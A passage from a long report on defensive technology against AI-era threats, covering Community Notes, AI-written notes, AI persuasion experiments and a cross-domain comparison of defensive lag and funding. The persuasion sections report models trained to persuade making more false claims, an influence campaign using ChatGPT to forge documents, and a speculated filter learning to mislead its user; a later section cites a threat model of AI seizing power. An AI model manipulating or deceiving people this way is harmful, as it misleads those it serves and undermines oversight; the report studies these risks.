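The real system adds many rules to this core. For example, if many raters reject a note for the same reason, the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.5. X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can check the results. In 2023 a note criticizing a Chinese official's post disappeared. X's owner, Elon Musk, has business interests in China, but when Buterin ran the code, he saw no sign that the company had intervened. He found that 40 of the first 50 raters had called the note helpful, but later raters liked it less, and their objections had triggered the higher threshold. He still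 concluded that a neutral system needs simple rules, because few people will trust a decision that takes this much work to explain.

### What a note changes

Notes slow a post's spread once they appear. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues followed about 238,000 posts and estimated that a displayed note cut later reposts by 62%, compared with similar posts without one. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) used a different method on posts from 2023 and estimated a 46% cut. Over a post's whole life, however, it found only 11.6% fewer reposts and 5.5% fewer views. Together, the 46% and 11.6% figures imply that about three quarters of the reposts had happened before the note arrived.

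The main weakness of Community Notes is that they often appear late. In the larger study, the median note appeared 18 hours after the post, while posts got half of their reposts in about six hours. An earlier study, *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023), found no drop in engagement with misleading posts that received notes, and suggested delay as a likely reason.

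Up to January 2025, X displayed only 8.3% of the notes that volunteers submitted, according to Truong and colleagues. They also cite a study of misleading posts with accurate proposed notes, in which readers never saw the note on 74% of the posts. If notes cut reposts by 11.6% on each of the other 26%, they would have reduced the spread of the whole group by about 3%. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different samples and X is more likely to display notes on popular posts. But immediate notes on all of those posts might have cut reposts by about half, so speed and coverage matter far more than better wording.

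There is less evidence about how notes affect what people believe than about how they affect the spread of misleading posts. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) reviews research in which people recognized misleading posts better when notes appeared beside them, and trusted the notes more than plain warning labels, whatever their politics. The effect may depend on the kind of rumor. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the system's first four years, describes a study in which notes worked well against rumors that people wanted to be true, while links to related news articles worked better against frightening ones.

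Notes don't seem to reform the people who post misleading claims. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) compared nearly 20,000 accounts over the four weeks before and after a correction and found no overall change in how much the accounts posted or in how many misleading posts they made. The quarter of accounts with the most misleading records posted about 10% more after a correction. An AI model judged which posts were misleading, so the finding depends partly on its judgment.

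### Coordinated votes

Because the system relies on agreement among raters, a small active group can have a large influence. In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) found that about 20% of raters supply about 80% of the ratings, and that the most active raters are also the most partisan. When they reran X's code without the ten most active raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes, about 3%, no longer qualified for display. Those ten people may just be diligent, but no committee chose them, and few readers know about them.

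Some groups try to influence which notes are displayed. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes users on Telegram who organized to get displayed notes hidden again. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a study with members of X's team, found that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7% of the weaker notes over the display threshold. The study tested only the core formula, and X has since added countermeasures.

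Truong and colleagues simulated the opposite problem, in which raters deliberately mark good notes as unhelpful. When these raters made up about 12% of all raters, the system stopped publishing any helpful notes. About 1.3 million people have rated at least one note, so sabotage on that scale might take more than 150,000 accounts. Hiding one particular note takes far fewer. According to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), the typical human-written note gets 23 raters and the typical AI-written note gets 12.

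Buterin suggested assigning notes to raters at random, which would stop a group from coordinating to rate a note it dislikes. But volunteers would then spend time on subjects they know little about, and the system is already short of ratings.

### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that propose notes, while human volunteers still decide which ones to show. The change has eased the shortage of notes. The number X displays each day rose by 86% in about a year, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). In June 2026, a single AI writer built by X's own team supplied 52% of the displayed notes while using only 22% of the volunteers' ratings. It saves volunteers' time by discarding drafts that are unlikely to win approval and withdrawing notes that get poor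 early ratings.

AI notes seem good by the system's own standard. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers the first seven months, found that X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared 1,614 of its notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the center and on the right all rated the AI notes higher on average, though the gap was smallest on the right. But X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. At that time AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes came later and collected fewer ratings.

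AI writers are worse at judging when a note is needed. In the R Street data, half of the "not helpful" ratings on AI notes came from raters who said the post didn't need one, often because the program had fact-checked a joke. Human help with the writing hasn't solved this. When X tried notes that people and AI revise together, raters approved only 1.8% of them.

Notes have become faster, though perhaps not fast enough. By early 2026, a typical note that received a verdict got it about five hours after being written. The posts in X's widest feed for AI writers have a median age of about three hours. Adding these figures gives a crude estimate that a typical AI note would appear about eight hours after the post, by which time a post has usually collected more than half its reposts.

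The success of X's own AI writer also makes it harder to call the system decentralized. Anyone can run an AI writer, and X has published the code for its own, but in June one company's AI models wrote most of the notes that X's users saw. The volunteers can reject bad notes, but they can only approve notes that have been proposed.

### Prediction markets and labels of origin

Buterin's other favorite tool for information defense is the prediction market. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and trades at 60 cents, the traders as a group put the chance at roughly 60%. During the struggle over Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in 2023, Buterin found that such prices helped outsiders judge how much each new report mattered. He admits that the markets are flawed and that most attract too few traders, a shortage he hopes AI traders will fix.

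The evidence on the accuracy of prediction markets is mixed. Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University examined more than 2,500 markets on the 2024 American elections and found that 93% of those on PredictIt, which capped the size of bets, pointed to the right outcome. The figures were 78% for Kalshi and 67% for Polymarket, where far more money changed hands, so larger sums evidently don't guarantee better forecasts. In 2025, researchers at Columbia University estimated that about a quarter of Polymarket's trading over three years came from accounts that seemed to be trading with themselves or with partners, which makes a market look busier than it is.

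A market also needs someone to decide what happened. In 2025 traders put more than $200 million into a Polymarket question about whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit. When he appeared in a dark jacket that some newspapers called a suit, the two sides disputed the answer for days. Markets therefore work best on questions like election results, where nearly everyone eventually accepts the outcome, and help little with contested descriptions of events.

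Provenance labels avoid the argument about truth by showing only where a picture or video came from. Under the main standard, Content Credentials, a camera or an AI program attaches a signed record to each file, and any later change to the record breaks the signature. The weak point is the platforms. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with this record to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers anything about its origin, in a description they had to open.

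Even a visible label may not make AI-written arguments less persuasive. When Stanford researchers showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy, the arguments changed opinions by nearly the same amount whether or not they were labeled as AI-written. This is reasonable, since a good argument doesn't become worse because a machine wrote it. A label matters more for a fake video, where viewers' belief depends on assuming that a camera recorded real events.

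### What AI adds to persuasion

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 AI models and measured their opinions before and after. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect on opinions by up to 51%, while tailoring the arguments to each person added little. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them produce more factual-sounding claims and get a larger share of them wrong.

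Lin and colleagues tested chatbot persuasion during real elections in *Persuading Voters Using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025). Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points toward her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier studies found for political advertisements. In Canada and Poland the following year, chatbots moved opposition voters by about ten points.

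These experiments paid people to read and reply. Real campaigns have to win attention first, and OpenAI's report of October 2026 suggests that this is still hard. According to The Record, a security news site, OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian campaign and an Iranian one. The Iranian operators' AI-written social media comments drew little notice, but the operators also invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The Russian operators set up a research center in Latin America, staffed it with local people who apparently didn't know whom they worked for, and used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents. Some of the resulting claims spread far enough that officials denied them.

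The more successful parts of both campaigns borrowed the credibility of real institutions. Community Notes can correct a post that links to an article by an invented journalist, but it doesn't help an editor check whether a contributor exists. That check is closer to cyber defense, because nearly everyone agrees that inventing a journalist is deceptive.

Domestic campaigns are harder to classify. By October 11, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos that campaigns made at least partly with AI for this year's American midterm elections, and more than 70% of them didn't disclose it, according to Fortune. Some used AI only in place of stock footage, while one showed a Senate candidate in Texas giving an invented speech. A disclosure rule would treat both kinds the same, although only the second deceives anyone about what a person said.

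### Is manipulation easier than protection?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, thinks AI favors the attacker here. He argued in 2018 that manipulating a person is a straightforward optimization problem, because the manipulator can check whether the target now holds the desired view or does the desired thing, and keep whatever works. A defender has no comparable test, since nobody knows how to distinguish in general between manipulation and a useful argument that changes someone's mind. Cutting off all outside contact would block manipulation but also stop people from learning. Dai raised the same worry about Buterin's d/acc essay when it was published.

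The persuasion experiments give this argument some support. Hackenburg and colleagues could train models to persuade because they could score each conversation by how far it moved the person's opinion. A defensive system has no similar score for whether the person was right to change their mind.

In a 2025 response to the forecast *AI 2027*, Buterin argues that people won't have to face a super-persuader alone. Each of them could have a personal AI, running on their own device, that reads incoming messages and warns of tricks. Even if it were somewhat weaker than the attacker's AI, the user and the AI together might resist the attack, since pointing out a missing source is easier than inventing a convincing story. A 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand offers evidence that AI can help people reason better. A short conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory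 they had endorsed by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

That study also shows the difficulty, because the chatbot corrected people by persuading them. A filter could use the same skill to mislead its user, who might not notice. If designers reward the filter for pleasing its user, it will learn to hide unwelcome facts. If they instead decide which views it should treat as correct, they become the authority that Buterin wants to avoid.

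Community Notes offers a third target, approval from people who usually disagree, and X's AI writer shows that developers can train for it. This is the best available answer to Dai because it gives defenders their own score to train for. But approval doesn't guarantee accuracy, and Miller and colleagues measured how raters judged the AI notes, not how many were true. They cite a study that found 97% of a sample of notes about Covid vaccines entirely accurate, but it predates the AI writers. Since training for persuasion made other models less accurate, outsiders should repeat this kind of accuracy check on AI-written notes as they multiply.

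A personal filter could do some jobs without determining what is true. It could warn that a message imitates the user's bank, that a quoted document doesn't exist, or that fifty accounts posted the same sentence within a minute. Buterin wants cryptocurrency wallets and browsers to include scam warnings by default, since people who need them are unlikely to install them. Dai's argument is much stronger when an AI tries to change someone's values over months of friendly conversation without saying anything false. To protect that person, a filter would need to identify which changes they would endorse after careful thought, and nobody has found a way to measure that.

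## Which domain is furthest behind

A domain's lag is the time between attackers gaining a capability and defenses covering most of the people, machines or places exposed to it. It includes the time it takes to develop a defense and the time it takes people to adopt it. Sometimes the defense comes first. Microsoft released its Windows fix two months before WannaCry struck in 2017, so the damage came entirely from slow adoption. With Covid, regulators authorized the first vaccines eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and half the world's people were fully vaccinated about a year later. For long-range nuclear missiles, the lag is 69 years and growing, because the Soviet Union tested the first one in 1957 and no country can yet stop a large attack.

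Nobody can calculate the lag for an attack that hasn't happened, and in information defense people may not agree on when an attack began. Four measures are easier to observe:

- Response time is how long defenders need once they know of an attack.
- Coverage is the share of those exposed whom a defense protects now, in 2026.
- Relative cost is what the defender spends for each dollar the attacker spends.
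- Measurability is whether anyone can tell that a defense has worked.

### The domains side by side

This autumn's cyber figures are worse than the older ones. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were already using, compared with about 55 days in Verizon's 2024 report, though the two companies studied different organizations. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the security firm Rapid7 found attackers began using high-severity flaws within three days on average. These figures suggest a typical exposure of about 12 weeks.

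The table uses the Moody's figure and takes the others from the evidence on each domain. Physical defense has two rows because drones and nuclear missiles give opposite results.

| Domain | Response time | Coverage in 2026 | Defender's cost per attacker's dollar | Can anyone measure success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 87 days to patch a flaw under attack | 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported have a patch | No reliable figure; copying a fix is nearly free, but installing it isn't | Yes, by counting fixes and updated machines |
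| Biological | 11 months to the first Covid vaccines | Few buildings have clean air, and 36 of 38 DNA suppliers filled a dangerous test order | Very high; one vial against billions of vaccine doses | Partly; laboratories can test lamps and masks, but not against an unknown pathogen |
| Physical, drones | Minutes | Good around Kyiv, thin in most places | $0.30 with interceptor drones, $114 with Patriot | Yes, by counting drones shot down |
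| Physical, nuclear missiles | Under half an hour, or too late | 44 American interceptors, enough for about ten warheads | About $86 with interceptors in orbit | Only in scripted tests |
| Information | About 8 hours for an AI-written note | Readers saw a note on 26% of misleading posts for which someone had proposed an accurate one | Unknown | Only by whether opposing raters agree |

These figures come from different years and measure different things, so they are enough to rank the domains only where the gaps are large. The 12% for cyber, for example, is the share of flaws that maintainers had fixed. The share of machines that have installed the fixes must be lower.

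Other cyber figures look worse than they are. *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports data from the security company Detectify on 1,293 firms, where 86% to 97% of the serious flaws still open were at least 90 days old. But a firm that fixes 90 of its 100 flaws in a week and never fixes the other ten will soon have only old flaws left. The figure shows that firms leave some flaws open for a long time, but not how fast they fix a typical one.

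### Where the order depends on the measure

Biology has the slowest response time of any domain, and it falls even further behind when the harm done during the delay is counted. If each round of infection took five days and nobody changed their behavior, a disease only as contagious as the first strain of Covid could go from 100 cases to billions in about 12 weeks, before any vaccine was ready. The World Health Organization estimates that Covid caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, even though people did change their behavior. Malicious software can spread faster than any biological virus, but owners can usually restore their machines from backups.

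Defense against nuclear missiles is furthest behind on coverage, since an attack by Russia or China would overwhelm even the shield that CBO costed. Biodefense is probably furthest behind on cost. Scharfman and Strahle put the cost of synthesizing a pathogen below $100,000. At $10 each, one vaccine dose for everyone alive would cost about $80 billion, or 800,000 times as much. That ratio overstates the defender's disadvantage, because a synthesized virus is not yet a working weapon, and air filters bought once protect against many diseases. But even if it is a thousand times too high, the corrected ratio would be 800, far above the 86 for interceptors in orbit.

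Information defense is the least measurable domain, even for military planners, who can't report how much of a defense is in place if they haven't defined it. A US congressional committee has complained that officials confuse information warfare, cyberwarfare, influence operations and cognitive warfare, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Davitch (2026), a colonel who teaches at the National Defense University, writes that the offensive side has entered military discussion while the defensive side "remains doctrinally undefined."

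Cyber doesn't come last on any of the four measures, although conditions may be changing fastest there. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reported that the number of publicly disclosed flaws passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for all of 2025. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. In one week, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA, which suggests that hurried patches are breaking systems. If so, owners have a good reason to install fixes slowly, and it will be hard to shorten the adoption lag by urging them to hurry.

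### What earlier comparisons found

Few people have ranked the domains directly. A 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum rated the current offense-defense balance in each, as part of asking whether defensive AI could stop an AI capable of seizing power. It rated biology as strongly offense-dominant and cyber as moderately so. The balance in information was unclear, though offense may be ahead when the target is a whole population, and the balance in physical defense depended on the context. The post called these ratings speculative and noted that, with no past AI takeovers to learn from, thinking about the threat relies on extrapolation, analogies and thought experiments.

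Events since then have changed the basis for some ratings more than others. Ukraine's cheap interceptors have improved the balance against drones. In cyber, defenders got the strongest models first but have fixed only a fraction of the flaws the models found. In biology, the United States adopted DNA screening rules for the research it funds but also canceled vaccine projects. Biology is probably still in last place, since none of these changes put protection into many buildings or homes.

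In January, Amodei called biology "by far the area I'm most worried about," because of how many people an attack could kill and how hard it is to defend against one. He thought cyberattacks were much less likely to kill people, and had some hope that defenders could keep up with enough investment. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June after the release of Mythos Preview, described the cyber risks as already real and said that biological risks "may soon follow." He still considered biology the more severe risk, but the danger had arrived first in cybersecurity, which he thought was easier to defend. Amodei runs a company that sells AI for both security and biology, so he knows the models well and has an interest in how governments respond.

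In the widest survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts to estimate the harm from 24 risks by 2030. The survey ran for three rounds in late 2025, and the experts could see each other's anonymous answers and revise their own. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On average, the experts estimated a 21.0% chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, and 12.8% from false information, if governments and companies carried on as they were. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the estimate for weapons and cyberattacks fell to 12%.

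The survey can't show whether biology or cyber is further behind, because it puts them in the same category. The financial threshold also means that a costly cyberattack with no deaths counts as a catastrophe. The experts named information as one of the most vulnerable sectors, alongside finance and national security, but "information" there means an industry in a list adapted from official business statistics, which only partly overlaps with information defense. The uncertainty ranges for the two estimates, 15.1% to 27.5% and 8.9% to 18.1%, overlap. The experts also answered months before Mythos Preview, and before the run of serious incidents that led some specialists to call this October "Black October," according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #84*.

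The latest *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., February 2026), a review of the evidence commissioned by governments, doesn't rank the domains. It cites one study suggesting that offense has the advantage in biology and that AI may increase that advantage. It describes the balance in cyber as uncertain and likely to depend partly on who gets access to the best models. Project Glasswing has since shown that early access alone doesn't get flaws fixed. The report also found little evidence in any domain that measures to make society more resilient to AI are effective.

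These comparisons mostly agree about biology, but they are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than separate measurements would be. The forum post cites Buterin's 2023 essay, and Moulange, whose argument about vials and vaccine doses draws on RAND, helped write the *International AI Safety Report*.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organizations that are slow to adopt new technology, points out that forecasts in which cyber defense catches up assume that companies invest in it. Air filters and food reserves also depend on investment.

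### Spending by domain

No one seems to publish a single account of defensive spending across the four domains. Figures for the US government give a rough picture.

| Domain | Program | Money for one year |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Golden Dome, received last year | $24.4 billion |
| Cyber | Security of civilian agencies, requested for 2025 | $13 billion |
| Biological | Development, purchase and stockpiling of emergency medicines, 2024 | $2.8 billion |
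| Information | The State Department's center against foreign propaganda, before it closed in December 2024 | $0.06 billion |

The biological row adds up the budgets of the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, Project BioShield and the Strategic National Stockpile. It leaves out basic research and the CDC's monitoring, just as the cyber row leaves out the military and private companies, which pay for most cyber defense. Even so, the missile shield received almost nine times as much as emergency medicines. But low spending is a poor measure of how far behind a domain is, since the United States has spent about $400 billion on missile defense and nuclear missiles are still the threat it is least able to stop.

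Money from AI companies is even harder to divide by domain. Bengio and colleagues list a $25 billion pledge by the OpenAI Foundation to causes that include resilience to AI, along with $50 million from OpenAI itself, $10 million from Anthropic and up to £4 million in British government grants, but they don't break down any of these sums.

### Biology, nuclear weapons or information

There is a strong case that nuclear defense is furthest behind. No other threat has gone so long without a working defense, and the Rutgers team estimates that a large nuclear war would put billions of lives at risk, mostly through hunger. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons, making them takes large facilities that are hard to hide, and a government that launches a missile can expect one in return. Deterrence has provided protection that shields can't, though it could fail. AI hasn't yet made it much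 easier for small groups to get a bomb. Famine is the part of the danger that defenders could reduce most cheaply, and they are nearly as unprepared for it as they are in biology. Someone who thinks nuclear war is more likely than an engineered plague could reasonably put food reserves first.

Information defense may be furthest behind for different reasons. Training can make AI more persuasive, and nobody has found a general way to tell persuasion from manipulation, so defenders may be losing without knowing it. Defenses in other domains also depend on people believing warnings. However, real campaigns have struggled to get the attention that paid participants gave chatbots in experiments. We can't tell from the evidence whether information defense is furthest behind.

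In biology, responses are slow, coverage is thin and the cost ratio is unfavorable to defenders. An attack could kill millions of people, and AI may be increasing the number of people able to carry one out. The main objection is that attackers may not have the capability yet, in which case the lag hasn't begun. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without a noticeable rise in biological attacks, and Kaelber doubts that AI can invent a wholly new virus.

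That objection affects when the lag starts more than how long it lasts. If unskilled attackers gained the ability in 2029 and it took ten years from today to put clean air and respirators within reach of most people, the lag would be about seven years. If attackers didn't gain it until 2036, defenders would have to start now to cover most people by then. If defenders waited for proof of the capability before starting, the lag would be the full ten years.

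The evidence therefore supports ranking biology as the furthest behind of the domains where defenders could close the gap. The case is fairly strong when biology is compared with cyber and drones, where defenders can measure their progress and a failure usually kills far fewer people. It is weaker when biology is compared with nuclear weapons, because the ranking then depends on how reliable deterrence is and how many people could soon build a pathogen, and nobody has measured either.

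## What full coverage would require

To close the gap in biology or any other domain, defenders need good equipment, but someone also has to pay for it, and most of the people exposed have to be using it before attackers are ready. Supporters of d/acc also have to choose the right technologies and cover every important domain. When 80,000 Hours asked Buterin what critics had told him, he said nearly everyone likes the idea, and then asks either who will fund it or what happens if there are only five years to do it.

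### The bill

Buterin told 80,000 Hours that many basic measures against disease would need "maybe at most $5 billion of government money" and no coercion. He was talking mostly about getting measures such as air cleaning and better vaccines ready, and deploying them everywhere would cost more. The table gives a rough estimate of the cost for the United States, using round prices.

| Measure | Assumption | Cost |
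|---|---|---|
| Fix every candidate flaw that Anthropic has found in open-source code | 38,000 flaws, $2,000 of skilled work each | $0.08 billion |
| A reusable respirator for every person | 340 million at $35 | $12 billion |
| A year's wheat for every person | 77 million tons at $250 | $19 billion |
| Air filters in commercial and public buildings | 100 billion square feet, one $250 filter per 500 | $50 billion |
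| Backup power for every household | 130 million kits at $5,000 | $650 billion |

The first four rows come to about $81 billion, a little over three years of Golden Dome's funding at last year's level. New filter cartridges might add $10 billion a year. Buterin's $5 billion would equip about a tenth of the buildings. The table has no row for a missile shield because even the $1.2 trillion design would fail against Russia or China. It also has no row for information defense because nobody can say what full coverage would consist of.

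### Why the market won't pay it

Suppose a café owner can buy a $250 filter that prevents $2,000 worth of illness a year. The owner gains perhaps $100 of that, because the staff miss fewer shifts. The other $1,900 goes to customers and the people they would have infected, most of whom will never know the filter exists. The owner has no business reason to buy it.

Open-source defenses are public goods by design, meaning that suppliers can't easily exclude anyone from them and one person's use leaves just as much for others. If a company spends $100 million on a vaccine and publishes the recipe, it has to compete with factories that spent nothing on research. Buterin concedes that reducing central control "inherently frustrates many traditional business models," and in 2025 he classified most of the leading projects in vaccines and other d/acc fields as proprietary.

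Patents don't solve the problem either, because they reward what sells. Moulange gives the example of GlaxoSmithKline, which worked on a tuberculosis vaccine for 24 years and then all but shelved it in favor of a shingles vaccine that used the same technology.

### What donors have raised

The first large d/acc fund came from a publicity stunt. In 2021 the makers of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu sent Buterin half of all the coins. The Defiant's *Vitalik and CryptoRelief Mobilize $100M To Combat Future Pandemics* reports that he destroyed 90% of his coins, then worth over $6 billion on paper, and gave the rest to CryptoRelief, an Indian Covid charity. He expected the charity to get at most $25 million for them, but it got $470 million and spent more than half of that in India.

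Much of the remainder came back to Buterin for research on Covid and other airborne diseases, which is how Balvi started. The first announcement was for $100 million, and Blockworks' *Buterin, Nailwal double down on funding Covid-19 research* reported another $90 million the following year. One result, after four years of funding, is an open-source Covid vaccine from the Indian company PopVax, which was heading for clinical trials in Australia this spring, according to Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs PopVax's Open-Source COVID Vaccine Push*.

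Much more money became available this year when Ransohoff, Petty and Sok (2026) announced Intercept in *Ending respiratory infections*. Intercept is a $500 million fund for air cleaning and for preventive products that each work against many respiratory viruses. They had asked about 40 scientists, investors and regulatory experts why nobody had cleaned the air as engineers cleaned drinking water a century ago. The reasons given were that the work is technically difficult and that such broad products suit neither charities nor companies.

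The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit parent, said in March that it expected to invest at least $1 billion across all its programs over the following year. Its $25 billion pledge covers curing diseases as well as resilience to AI. In June, Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that more than $130 million in grants for resilience were close to completion. The grants cover biology, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. Only the first two match domains on Buterin's chart.

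In September OpenAI promised $1 billion to help the operators of essential services defend their computers. The money will take the form of subsidized access to its cyber models, training, technical support and partnerships, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. The Hewlett Foundation is putting $100 million into AI, biotechnology and quantum security, but for research and meetings on policy, according to Quantum Computing Report's *Hewlett Foundation Launches $100M Initiative Targeting AI, Biotechnology, and Quantum Security* (2026).

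| Funder | Amount | Buys equipment or services for defenders? |
|---|---|---|
| Balvi's founding money, 2022 and 2023 | $190 million | Mostly research |
| Intercept, 2026 | $500 million | Mostly product development |
| OpenAI Foundation, resilience grants, 2026 | Over $130 million | Not yet known |
| Hewlett Foundation, 2026 | $100 million | No |
| OpenAI, 2026 | $1 billion | Yes, largely its own products |

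Entrepreneur First's investments are far smaller, at up to $250,000 per company.

This year's commitments add up to about $1.7 billion, nine times Balvi's founding money. In 2024 Buterin thought society could push defensive technology "50 times harder" than it was. More than half of the $1.7 billion is OpenAI's offer, and its worth depends on prices that OpenAI sets. If OpenAI's entire offer went to the country's 50,000 or so community water systems, each would get $20,000, which wouldn't pay for one security specialist. Even at face value, the $1.7 billion is 2% of the $81 billion bill. Donors can develop defenses, but only governments or building owners have enough money to install them.

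### Dividing the money

Buterin has worked for years on ways to fund public goods without a central committee. The best known is quadratic funding, in which donors give to projects and a shared pool tops up the donations. The organizers calculate what a project should receive by taking the square root of each donation, adding the roots and squaring the sum. The table shows three invented projects that each raised $100.

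| Project | Donations | Total under the rule | Paid by the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular payment app | 100 people give $1 | $10,000 | $9,900 |
| Obscure encryption library | 4 people give $25 | $400 | $300 |
| One rich donor's favorite | 1 person gives $100 | $100 | $0 |

The rule rewards broad support, so a single wealthy donor can't steer the pool. But the rich donor could open 100 accounts, give $1 from each and collect $9,900, so the organizers need to confirm that every donor is a different person. The rule also gives very little to the encryption library, although the app may depend on it. Buterin accepts the criticism that quadratic funding becomes a popularity contest, in which projects have to campaign and nobody funds the ones in the background. Cyber defense is short of money for this kind of background software. Kevin Owocki, a founder of the funding platform Gitcoin, lists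 OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic, as an underfunded example (Owocki (2026), in *d/acc Ecosystem*).

Buterin's newer scheme, deep funding, is meant to fix this by giving jurors easier questions. He cites a study in which people offered about $80 whether the money would save 2,000 birds or 200,000, which suggests that people can't put a value on large abstract benefits. In deep funding, jurors decide which of two projects contributed more to a third. Suppose they decide that 30% of a messaging app's value comes from an encryption library, and that 20% of the library's value comes from a small package that generates random numbers. If the app earns $1 million, the package is due 6%, or $60,000, even if none of the app's users has heard of it. Jurors answer only a random sample of the questions. Anyone can submit an AI model that answers the rest, and the organizers combine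 the models in whatever mix best fits the jurors' answers.

Neither method has handled sums close to the total cost. Gitcoin has distributed more than $60 million since 2019, and the first trial of deep funding offered $250,000. Deep funding also relies on software listing the other software it uses, and air filters and respirators have no such list. More importantly, both methods only divide money that someone else must provide, and so far the funders have mostly been people who got rich from cryptocurrency.

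### Making owners liable

Liability would bring in money from equipment owners. Lawmakers could hold an AI's users, its developers or the companies that offer it responsible for harm it causes. Buterin would also include the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks.

The weakness of this idea is that a catastrophe costs more than most owners have. Suppose a laboratory with $5 million in assets faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of a hijacking that would do $10 billion of harm, and $50,000 of better security would halve that chance. The improvement is worth $5 million to society but only $2,500 to the laboratory, which can lose no more than its assets, so the laboratory won't buy it. If the law also required the laboratory to carry $1 billion of insurance, the improvement would be worth $500,000 to the insurer, which could offer a lower premium to laboratories that made it.

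American nuclear plant operators have to carry insurance and contribute to a joint fund, which together cover about $16 billion of damage from an accident. There are only a few dozen plants, and investigators can tell which one leaked, whereas a court would struggle to divide the blame for a cyberattack that passed through thousands of hijacked machines.

No country seems to have adopted Buterin's version. The closest large experiment is the European Union's new product liability rules, which will cover software sold from December 9. They let people claim compensation for injury or property damage caused by an unsafe product, including one that is unsafe because its maker failed to supply security updates. The rules put pressure on manufacturers but not on a hospital that doesn't install updates, and they exempt open-source software that nobody sells.

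### Defenses that spread by default

Funding a defensive tool doesn't guarantee that people will use it. Moulange complains that researchers publish AI tools and announce that they will speed up vaccine development without asking whether vaccine developers want them or can fit them into their work. Moulange writes that "the tool isn't the defence" and proposes giving the intended users early prototypes and running controlled trials to measure how much faster they become. Researchers already run similar trials to measure how much AI helps novices with laboratory work.

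Defenses spread much more widely when fewer people have to act. Google began offering a second login step in 2011, and seven years later fewer than one in ten of its active accounts used it. In 2021 the company switched it on for 150 million people and reported that break-ins to those accounts fell by half. Browser updates spread the same way, because one company decides and most users do nothing. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit, gives websites free encryption certificates and renews them automatically. On about $3 million a year, it helped raise the encrypted share of pages loaded in Firefox from 58% in 2017 to 81% in early 2020.

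Equipment in buildings takes longer to spread. Fewer than 10% of American homes had a smoke alarm in 1975, and coverage didn't reach 95% until about 2000, even though alarms are cheap, protect the buyer's own family and had the backing of building codes. Air cleaning costs more, and most of its benefit goes to other people. If owners added it only when they replaced ventilation equipment that lasts 20 years, 80% coverage would take 16 years.

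Governments can turn some of these choices into defaults. They can mail a respirator to every home so that 130 million households don't each have to order one, though people would still have to wear it. From December 2027, the European Union will require makers of connected devices to supply security updates that install automatically by default where practical.

This approach is hard to reconcile with the "decentralized" in d/acc. Defaults spread fast because one organization controls them, and its mistakes spread fast too. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Using several independent suppliers, each with automatic updates, would limit the damage from any one error without making users do the work themselves.

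Some defenses may work without reaching everyone. Buterin grants that getting information defense to the whole public is very hard, especially within a few years. He suggests starting with the politicians, civil servants and company staff who would make the important decisions in an AI crisis, many of whom already consult several AI models. This would mean reaching only thousands of people, but it wouldn't protect an election, where every voter has a say.

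### Whether there is time

Buterin called the objection about time the most compelling he had heard. By his account in January 2025, critics in AI safety expected AI to match human abilities around 2028 and to become superintelligent, far beyond any person, around 2031. A country that started in 2026 and took ten years to clean its indoor air would finish in 2036.

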